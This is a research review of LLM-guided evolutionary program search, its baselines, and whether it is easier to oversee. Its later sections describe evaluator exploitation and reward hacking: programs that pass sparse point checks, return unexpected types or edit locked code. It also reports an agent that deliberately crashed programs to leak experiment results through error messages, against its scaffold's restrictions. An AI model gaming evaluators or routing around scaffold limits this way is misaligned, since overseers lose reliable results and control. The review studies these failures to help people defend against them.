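Some systems evolve agent scaffolds, where each candidate is a program that makes several model calls to answer a question. Gideoni and colleagues tested this approach on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. During the search, they measured each scaffold's accuracy on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times. They then tested the winning scaffold on the 2025 questions.

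The winners from ShinkaEvolve, the older system ADAS and independent sampling each lost more than 10 points of accuracy on the new questions. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model five or ten times and takes a majority vote lost only about 5 points and beat all of them.

The 2025 questions are probably harder, which would explain a loss common to every method. The additional loss seems to come from picking the scaffold with the luckiest score. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 repetitions of each question to reduce the standard deviation of a measured accuracy to half a point. That implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points with three repetitions. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the one with the highest score would on average appear about 5 points better than it is.

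When the researchers repeated the evaluation ten times, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of independent sampling's scaffold 49% of the time. An effective remedy improved only the evaluator, by re-testing the most promising scaffolds with more repetitions before choosing one and by comparing whole distributions of scores instead of averages. Independent sampling then picked a scaffold about as good as a majority vote of ten.

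### Evidence for a richer loop

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about elaborate loops in *CODEEVOLVE*. Their system combines islands with MAP-Elites and creates new programs in two ways. In one, the model refines a high-scoring program after seeing its recent ancestors. In the other, a model first rewrites the prompt, and the generator then applies the new prompt to a randomly chosen program. Both methods also show the generator a few other programs for inspiration.

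The researchers compared this design with a simpler evolutionary loop and with a version without evolution, in which every call received the original prompt and program. All versions used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, as the generator, and each ran three times. On the 32-circle packing task, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's reported result. On the 26-circle task, the simpler loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system's result. The full system found the best single solution on all nine problems but did not have the best average on two of them.

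In the logs from these runs, improvements quickly become scarce. On two of the problems, refining a program from the weakest quarter produced a better one 64% to 74% of the time, compared with only 12% or 13% for programs from the best quarter. Selecting in rounds is most efficient when each improvement is as easy to find as the last, which was far from true in these runs.

Assumpção and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with the same model and evaluation budget, and CodeEvolve had the best average on six of nine problems. But ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.476 on 26 circles, far below the 2.636 it reached with Gemini models in the other study. A ranking of loops from one model and configuration may not hold for others.

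Four problems appear in both studies, and both studies report results with Gemini 2.5 models. The table compares sequential sampling at $20 with CodeEvolve's best run.

| Problem | Better | Sequential sampling | CodeEvolve | Cost of CodeEvolve's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63590 | 2.63597 | $34.50 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | $51.50 |
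| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.519 | 1.554 | $70.80 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.880 | 0.871 | $66.70 |

This is only a rough check because the prompts and settings differed, but the richer loop has no visible advantage here. CodeEvolve did better on the last two problems with the cheaper Qwen model, reaching 1.513 and 0.881 for $23 and $27. A richer loop may help mainly when the model is weaker and samples are cheap, but none of these experiments varied both the loop and the model systematically enough to tell.

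Many reports of new results include no baseline. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many 1s as possible while avoiding any three rows and three columns that cross only in 1s. For about $15 to $30 per grid size, they settled three open cases exactly and gave lower bounds for 41 others. The system also found the known answer in four of seven cases that mathematicians had already solved. Two of the seven programs that reached the optimum do little more than print a finished grid. A computer can check the grids, but it is unknown whether a few hundred independent samples would also have found them.

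### An agent that runs its own experiments

In the systems above, the generator gets information about a program's behavior only when the evaluator runs it. AgenticEvolve, which Peng and colleagues described in October 2026, gives each island to an agent that can write and run test scripts between official evaluations. On the bin-packing task, the agent has access to the evaluator's method for generating items but not to the items themselves. The table shows how many more bins the final rules used than a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs.

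| Model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |

The last two columns compare very different loops. Even without experiments, AgenticEvolve keeps the agent's earlier attempts in a long-running conversation, while OpenEvolve builds a fresh prompt for every call. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on bin packing or on a job-scheduling task. How the loop passed on earlier results mattered little, as in the study by Gideoni and colleagues, but extra information about how programs behave mattered a good deal.

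One run shows how the agent used its experiments. It began with best fit, as FunSearch had, and tried the rule on 400 item sequences that it had generated. Bins with less than 20 units left accounted for 58% of the wasted space, because no item was that small. The agent then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would eventually waste. For an item of size s, its new rule favours the bin with the largest

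U(L) − U(L − s)

which is the expected reduction in waste from putting the item there. The agent tuned 13 numbers that define U on its own sequences. After ten experiments, it submitted its first program, which cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

Those experiments raised the cost of a bin-packing run from between $0.34 and $0.56 to between $1.08 and $4.48. At equal cost, the version with experiments was still ahead on bin packing, but on job scheduling the version without them made faster progress at first. Nobody has tested whether the version without experiments would catch up if it spent the whole larger budget on extra evaluations. On a set of 12 equations to recover from data, the agent recovered 11 for $6.54 with experiments, compared with 6 for $12.12 without them. Each version ran only once per equation.

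The generator in AgenticEvolve plans. It tried alternatives, scored them on its own test cases and kept the better ones before passing anything to the outer loop.

### Training the model during the search

A program database stores what the loop has found without changing the model. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop that also trains the model by reinforcement learning on its programs' scores. The model was an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, much smaller than those behind AlphaEvolve. The loop improved the best known results on circle packing and the first autocorrelation inequality.

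The main experiment compared runs with and without training across two models and four problems, and training consistently gave better results. In a new run with no further training, a trained model made faster progress than the original model, and some of the advantage carried over to other problems. The model had therefore learned something about improving programs as well as about the particular problem.

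Not every record required training. Assumpção and colleagues matched ThetaEvolve's packing of 26 circles for about $6, using a Qwen model without further training. On the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, they reached 1.513, compared with 1.50313 for ThetaEvolve and 1.50316 for AlphaEvolve.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) took the idea further with TTT-Discover, which trains a model on the single problem it is trying to solve. The model needs to succeed only once, so it does not matter if it becomes worse at other problems. With the same model and computing budget as ThetaEvolve, TTT-Discover produced significantly better results, which the paper attributes to its training objective and its method of choosing where to search.

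By October 2026, researchers were looking for more efficient ways to get the same benefit. The system in *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, and leaves the larger model that writes the programs unchanged. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system that updates an external memory after each scored attempt instead of training any model, and presents this as more efficient. If that holds up, much of what a model learns during a search may work equally well as text in a prompt.

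Training the generator during the run makes it harder to tell whether it plans. The model can get better at writing programs directly, without comparing alternatives. But reinforcement learning is also how reasoning models learned to try several approaches in their own text, and ThetaEvolve started from such a model. Any assurance about the model before the run would not cover the trained model, which would have to be tested again.

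### Tree search over whole programs

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) changes how the scaffold chooses the next program to revise. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how ERA combines a language model with tree search to write scientific programs that maximize a quality score. Each node in the tree is a complete program, so the search can return to an earlier one if a line of revisions stops improving. ERA produced expert-level software for predicting neural activity in zebrafish, analysing geographical data and calculating integrals. It reached this level when it drew on research ideas from outside sources, so the material people supply again partly explains the results.

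A comparison with AIDE, another system that arranges whole programs in a tree, is a better test of the tree itself. Gideoni and colleagues ran AIDE and their two baselines on ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours for each. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six of the ten, while independent sampling beat it on only two. Because the model's first programs almost never ran, the researchers had to let it repair them until they did in both baselines. Feedback was therefore essential on these tasks, though it did not have to come through a tree.

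The model plays the same role in a tree search as in an evolutionary loop. If a call to the model does no search, it still does none inside a tree search.

### Ten records for $28

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, describes a simple but useful loop that a single researcher built with about 400 lines of Python, a home computer and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The scaffold has no program database or islands. Each iteration makes one model call, with a prompt containing the best solver so far, a table of results and the last 12 ideas. The model writes a complete replacement, which the scaffold keeps only if its total score is higher.

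The task was to pack between 101 and 114 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. After 15 iterations and $27.72 in model fees, the system had beaten ten records on Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998. The improvements ranged from 2.4% to 5.4%, and Packomania accepted them.

The model contributed less to this than the headline suggests. According to Sander's log, the simple solver that the loop started from beat all ten records at iteration 0, before the loop called the model. Including two smaller packings that Sander also used as targets, the old records total about 57.4, the starting solver's results 59.39 and the final results 59.98, so the starting solver accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gain. It used standard optimization routines, so the old records for these sizes were probably weak. On the packings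 of 26 and 32 circles, the system only matched the records or came very close.

The loop improved on its starting point, mostly at the beginning. The first $4.96 raised the total by 0.57, and the remaining $22.76 raised it by 0.02. Sander did not compare the loop with 14 independent calls to the same model, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from feedback. The same approach did badly on a harder set of optimization problems, where 75% of attempts to generate code failed.

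*LABBOOK* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test of a loop without a population. Its agent writes one program per iteration, keeps short notes on what it has tried, and can look up any earlier program in a full log. On 49 programming problems, at matched cost, it scored 16% higher with one model and 21% higher with another than the best of three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve. This is good evidence that a loop can do without a population of competing programs. The paper didn't compare the agent with independent samples, so it doesn't show how much the notes and the log helped.

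### Hypotheses, predictions and a minimal prompt

A loop can also make the model follow the scientific method. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) required an agent to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, test it and then explain any difference from the prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The resulting program scored 0.842 on data for 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. A score of 1 means the program always ranks real binding sequences above shuffled ones, and 0.5 is chance.

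Smith then did a preregistered test of which parts of the method had helped. He ran ten versions of the loop ten times each on a smaller benchmark, all with the model GLM-4.7. The baseline was the expected best of 15 independent attempts. The table shows average scores after 15 iterations.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt with the task, the evaluator's interface and the last attempt | 0.890 |
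| Loop without the scientific-method steps | 0.846 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| Loop with every scientific-method step | 0.794 |

The full method did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts that used the prompt from the version without scientific-method steps. Smith had expected that removing parts could not improve the full method. The agents also predicted scores poorly. The actual score fell within their predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version, and their predictions did not get better as they went on.

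The minimal prompt is still a loop, since it passes on the last attempt, but its lead on the small benchmark is not strong evidence for feedback. The lead disappeared on a larger benchmark of 53 proteins, where the best program from the minimal loop scored 0.874, the best from a single independent attempt 0.876, and the best from the full method 0.877. Some of the apparent progress had come from fitting the small benchmark. In one run of another version, the score on the larger benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the agent continued to optimize for the small one.

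Smith concludes that such agents sample, select and recombine what training has already put into their weights. One model and one task are not enough evidence for that conclusion. Each "independent attempt" was also an agent session of about a million tokens, with web search available, rather than a single model call. The experiment does show that making this model write down hypotheses and predictions did not help it. AgenticEvolve's agents, by contrast, gained from running extra tests, which gave them new information.

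### What each study compared

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gideoni and colleagues, search methods | $20 budget, prompt, model family | ShinkaEvolve or a simple baseline | Baselines matched or beat it on 4 and 6 of 9 problems |
| Gideoni and colleagues, formulation | Budget and search methods | Four or eight coefficients | Every method went from 0.3521 to 0.3482 |
| Assumpção and colleagues | Qwen model and problems | Full, simpler or no evolution | The full system found the best solutions |
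| Kravatskiy and colleagues | Evolutionary settings and time limits | Complete solver or three functions | Three functions gave better packings |
| Peng and colleagues | Model, archive and number of official evaluations | Experiments on or off | Experiments gave better programs but cost more on the two design tasks |
| *ThetaEvolve* | Models and problems | Training on or off | Training consistently helped |
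| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | Model and computing budget | Training objective and search method | Better results than ThetaEvolve |
| Yuan and colleagues | Model, evaluator and cost | Notes and a log, or an evolving population | Notes and a log scored 16% to 21% higher |
| Sander | Model and targets | Nothing; there was no comparison loop | Ten records, all first beaten by the starting solver |
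| Smith | Model and iteration limit | Parts of the scientific method | 7 of 10 loops failed to beat independent attempts |

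## 2022 to 2026: are these loops easier to oversee?

Karnofsky expected a tool to be safe because a person reads its answer before acting on it. A generate-and-test loop lets that person inspect the search as well as the answer. In the parcel-packing script, one line of code counts the vans and another selects which program to keep. The scaffold can save every candidate with its score, and its owner can stop it between rounds. If a network did the same search internally, people would have to reconstruct it from hidden states, as researchers did for the small network that plays Sokoban.

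### The case for a visible search

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organization Ought, made a general argument for visible reasoning in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Developers can divide a task into steps that people understand and check each step, or they can train a system end to end on its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred checking steps because it works even if nobody can score the result and leaves less room for a system to score well without doing what people wanted.

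In 2023 Seth Herd applied similar reasoning to agents built around language models, in posts such as *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. Herd's "cognitive architecture" is a language model combined with memory, tools and code that directs its work. People can give such a system its goal in plain English and read much of its reasoning, and a separate model call can review each plan before the system carries it out. The argument is weaker if the written reasoning leaves out something that affected the decision.

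Evolutionary loops can produce very detailed records. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) collected 121 runs of four systems, with more than 10,000 edits. For each program, the collection includes the source code, the evaluator's raw output, the parent program and the prompt given to the model. It includes only runs whose programs can be retested with the original evaluator. With records like these, an investigator can trace a strange feature of a program back to the edit that introduced it.

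However, by Stuhlmüller and Byun's own distinction, an evolutionary loop mostly supervises outcomes. People can follow each step of the scaffold, but a standard loop keeps whichever program scores highest without checking why it scored well.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues saw this problem while using AlphaEvolve on mathematics. They describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in how they had set up a problem. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes arose when cheap language models served as judges, because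 their answers were unreliable.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which some programs got high scores from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type of data. The study followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. The research team built an interface that lets users test an evaluator before a long run, and another model scans the setup for known loopholes.

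The best-known public case came from the Japanese company Sakana AI in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used an evolutionary loop to write faster kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times on some tasks. Outside programmers reran the kernels and found that some of the largest speedups were false. Sakana then acknowledged that a memory fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Outsiders were able to catch this because Sakana had published the code, which supports the case for keeping records, but the false results had passed the company's own evaluator.

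A loop can also change code it isn't supposed to edit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to find rules for discarding part of a language model's stored context. Each rule had to keep a fixed number of entries, but the evaluator didn't check the number. One evolved program exploited this, so the researchers added a check. OpenEvolve also doesn't enforce locks on code when it applies edits, and in a later run another program achieved a similar effect by changing code that was supposed to be locked. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one.

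### How often it happens

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited the best program from each of 600 runs. They used OpenEvolve and two other evolutionary methods, all with the model GPT-5 mini, on five tasks. Each run produced 200 programs. The table shows how often the best program failed to do its task.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs won by such a program |
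|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that misreports its price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving requests to a language model | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

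The evaluators for the last two tasks check the program's output themselves, which probably explains the zeros. The logs already recorded how many requests each server answered, so the researchers could filter out those winners easily. To catch the other exploits, they had to rerun the programs. For the misreported prices, they also had to compare each plan's network with the real one.

Rare exploits can greatly affect published results. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method appeared to do five times as well as independent sampling. But its winning program scheduled only three transactions, and the advantage fell to 2% once the researchers audited the results and removed such programs. After the audit, with equal spending on tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

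The rate also depends on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winners they checked placed every transaction.

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used a second model to inspect each program for exploits, instead of examining winners. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square. The second model flagged 7.8% of the programs from GPT-5.2-Codex in one setup and 16.6% in another, but none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two models, one task and two runs of each setup.

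Oved and colleagues found no exploits on circle packing, so the task can't explain the difference. Ishibashi and colleagues used agents that can read the evaluation code, and their evaluator probably also had weaker checks. Without the inspecting model, the highest score in their runs was above 10 billion, although the best real packings score about 2.636. But when they discarded every score above 3 after the runs had finished, the best remaining packing was as good as the best one found with the inspecting model. They could choose 3 as the limit only because people already know roughly how good a packing can be. On an open problem, a score 2% above the record could come from either an exploit or a real discovery, and a limit like this couldn't separate them.

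Some evaluators leak information that no program uses. Peng and colleagues audited 90 runs of bin packing and job scheduling, in which 131 evaluations failed. In 120 of those failures, the error message revealed where the evaluator was stored. They found no program that tried to read the evaluator or the hidden test data.

### How selection finds a fault

An evolutionary loop can find exploits even if no model call searches for them. As in best-of-N sampling, a bug that gets the top score can be very rare and still be selected if there are enough candidates. The scaffold compares only scores, so it can't distinguish such a bug from a good idea.

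Feedback then makes the bug more common. The scaffold puts the winner into later prompts as an example to improve, and many of the new programs inherit its fault. In the worst scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score it produces. This is worse than in repeated sampling, where the rate of wrongly accepted answers stays the same from one draw to the next.

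Choosing the best of several runs selects for exploits again. In the scheduling task, 3 of 120 runs (2.5%) ended with an exploit. If every run had that chance, a researcher who kept the best of 40 runs would publish an exploit about 64% of the time.

Models may also exploit an evaluator on purpose. A reasoning model may notice a loophole and write about using it, and a strong model may understand the evaluator well enough to find one quickly. The program database alone is often not enough to tell deliberate exploitation from an accident, because both can produce the same code. For someone who wants a working scheduler, checking the output with code that the candidate can't change is mostly the right remedy either way.

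If the generator is an agent with access to files and a command line, that access needs limits too. *Evo-Bench* (2026) lets models rewrite an agent's scaffold and gives them the expected answers so they can diagnose failures. A sandbox stops the rewritten agent from seeing those answers, and another model audits every run because simple pattern matching misses some exploits.

### Readable programs and unreadable ones

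FunSearch's short functions showed mathematicians a symmetry they could use themselves. AlphaEvolve can produce equally useful programs if people ask for them. Georgiev and colleagues got more general and readable constructions by showing the system only its earlier solutions for small problem sizes, which made it more likely to find a simple pattern.

Programs from search mode are usually hard to interpret, but their results can still be useful. For a problem related to the Kakeya conjecture, Tao based a paper on constructions found by such programs. Even a general construction may need human work. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve first produced complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers replaced them by hand with simpler ones and got a better result.

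Programs can also become harder to read as a run continues. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states. An early program added one simple layer to a known design, while the one from the end of the run had complicated gates and extra penalties. The evolved probes improved less on the final tests than their search scores had suggested, and the researchers report unintentional reward hacking, another name for evaluator exploitation.

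The number of programs is an even bigger obstacle. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, an AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. At 1,000 lines an hour, a person would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to read 10,000 programs of 1,000 lines each. Reading only the edits would be much faster, but nobody is likely to read them all. In practice, an overseer looks at the best few programs and some summary of the rest.

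### Steering a run with EvoMaestro

Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, built an interface for this kind of summary. They built it because existing systems gave users little or no way to pause a run, redirect it or drop an unpromising line of programs. Users could always shut the process down, but that is of little help to someone who wants to correct a search and let it continue.

EvoMaestro shows the whole population as a tree and marks programs that score at least 15% higher than their parents. Users can suggest a change in plain English, merge two programs, or ban one so that the scaffold never picks it as a parent again. They can also let the loop run freely, have it pause between generations, or approve each new program.

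One of the paper's authors used it for about 16 hours over a week to route traffic in a computing cluster, without writing any code himself. Programs had 50 seconds to find a route, but he noticed that the best ones stopped after 20 seconds or less. He told the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the best score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging two programs with complementary methods raised it to 45,000, and by the end of the week it was 45,800.

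Twelve other people compared EvoMaestro with ShinkaEvolve's web interface. They rated their understanding of the run at an average of 6.2 out of 7 with EvoMaestro and 4.7 without it, and reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. The study didn't test whether steering leads to better programs. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood a run, and people who feel well informed can still miss an exploit.

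Much of that understanding came from a language model. Users gave their highest rating to a chat assistant that explains code. By default, the interface also groups programs by the generator's descriptions of its edits, not by the code. If the generator describes an exploit as a clever shortcut, the summary may repeat that description. The marks for large improvements could help, because a program that scores five times as high as its parent deserves a close look however the generator describes it.

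### A proof checker as the evaluator

If a search keeps only programs that pass a proof checker, people can trust the results without understanding the search. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues used this approach in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (November 2026). Researchers can seldom test large quantum programs, because today's quantum computers are too small to run them and ordinary computers can simulate only special cases.

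The researchers write a specification in Lean that states what the program must do and how to count its cost. They leave gaps for the program, its claimed cost and the proofs, and teams of agents based on Gemini 4 fill them in. A separate verifier checks each submission in a clean sandbox. It accepts a submission only if the original theorems and definitions are unchanged and the proofs use only Lean's standard axioms, so agents can't succeed by weakening a theorem or assuming the answer.

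The agents' programs reduced the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are operations that require many resources on error-corrected quantum computers. The reduction was by a factor of 11.8 for a simulation of fusion fuel, 8.2 for a light-driven chemical reaction, 2.5 for an enzyme that breaks down medicines and 290 for computing the arcsine function. For arcsine, an earlier stage limited to circuits that an ordinary computer could test in seconds had already achieved a factor of about 260. Lifting that restriction and relying on proofs reduced what remained by another 11%.

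The search behind these programs would be hard for anyone to follow, but people could trust the proofs without following it. Agent teams shared results on a wiki and discussed unproven ideas in online conferences every four hours. In the chemical reaction problem, the record changed hands between teams eight times after the first team's initial run.

They did have to get the specifications right, and the agents found loopholes in those too. Some candidates had a lower official resource count without being better circuits, because of how a specification counted Toffoli gates, which act on three qubits. Suppose a specification counts each Toffoli gate as one T gate when it actually requires four. A circuit made entirely of Toffoli gates then appears to need a quarter of the T gates it actually needs. Lean will accept a proof of the lower figure, because the theorem is true under the counting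 rule as written. Researchers and agent teams closed such loopholes by revising the specifications.

Even a specification without loopholes may define the wrong goal. The one for the chemical reaction requires the program to work on every input, including ones that can't occur in nature, so it rules out programs that would be good enough in practice. Qubits times T gates is also a poor measure of the resources a program needs on some designs of quantum computer. The three scientific results are still improvements, since the new programs use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than the old ones.

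Proofs still leave people much less to check. In *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), AI agents used a similar method to prove nine quantum algorithms correct. Once people have audited the shared framework, they need to review less than 1% of the code for each algorithm, mainly the statement of the problem and the list of operations the computer can perform.

Many uses of evolutionary loops have no theorem to prove. For example, nobody can state in Lean that a scheduling rule will suit next year's workloads in a data centre. Formal checking has limits in mathematics too. Georgiev and colleagues had a computer-checked proof for one of their three-dimensional Kakeya constructions, but they had to check the arguments in four and five dimensions by hand. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof.

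### If a model were certified not to search

Suppose researchers could prove that a particular model does no internal search during a whole call, from reading the prompt to finishing the answer. A proof that covered only a single forward pass would be weaker, because a reasoning model could still compare several approaches in the text it writes.

It would follow that, in a single call, the model had not compared several draft programs and returned the best, or compared a legitimate program with an exploit and selected the exploit. It could still return an exploit by accident, or because training had made that kind of code likely. Neither requires search, just as Demski's heat-seeking missile can hit its target without comparing trajectories.

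A certificate that the model compares no alternatives internally would make the loop's records more informative, because the scaffold's log would then contain every program the system considered before choosing one. Without it, the model might have rejected many others that the log doesn't show. Even with the certificate, the log could omit what the programs tried while they ran, which can be millions of constructions in AlphaEvolve's search mode. The certificate also would not fix flaws in the evaluator, so selection would favour programs that exploit them as strongly as before.

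If something else runs the model's code, the certificate is a poor guide to what the system can do, as the search programs in *Thought of Search* showed. If the code can also call a language model, one answer can start a new loop, as in Veedrac's story about paperclips. Georgiev and colleagues tested a contained version of this by letting AlphaEvolve write programs that call language models.

Peng and colleagues found an agent running a search that its scaffold was supposed to prevent. In their comparison runs without experiments, the agent could submit programs for official evaluation but could not run its own tests. In one bin-packing run, the agent first checked whether it would see the text of an error message. It then submitted a program that simulated about 150 packing rules on made-up items and deliberately crashed, with the rankings in the error message. The program used no hidden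 data, but it let the agent run the kind of experiment that the researchers had disabled.

A certificate about the model would not have prevented this, because an ordinary computer made the comparison. In later work, the researchers restricted the feedback that the agent receives. Other limits on the scaffold would also help, such as capping each program's running time and preventing candidate programs from calling a model or reaching the network. People can check these limits by reading and testing the scaffold, even if no one knows how the model works inside.
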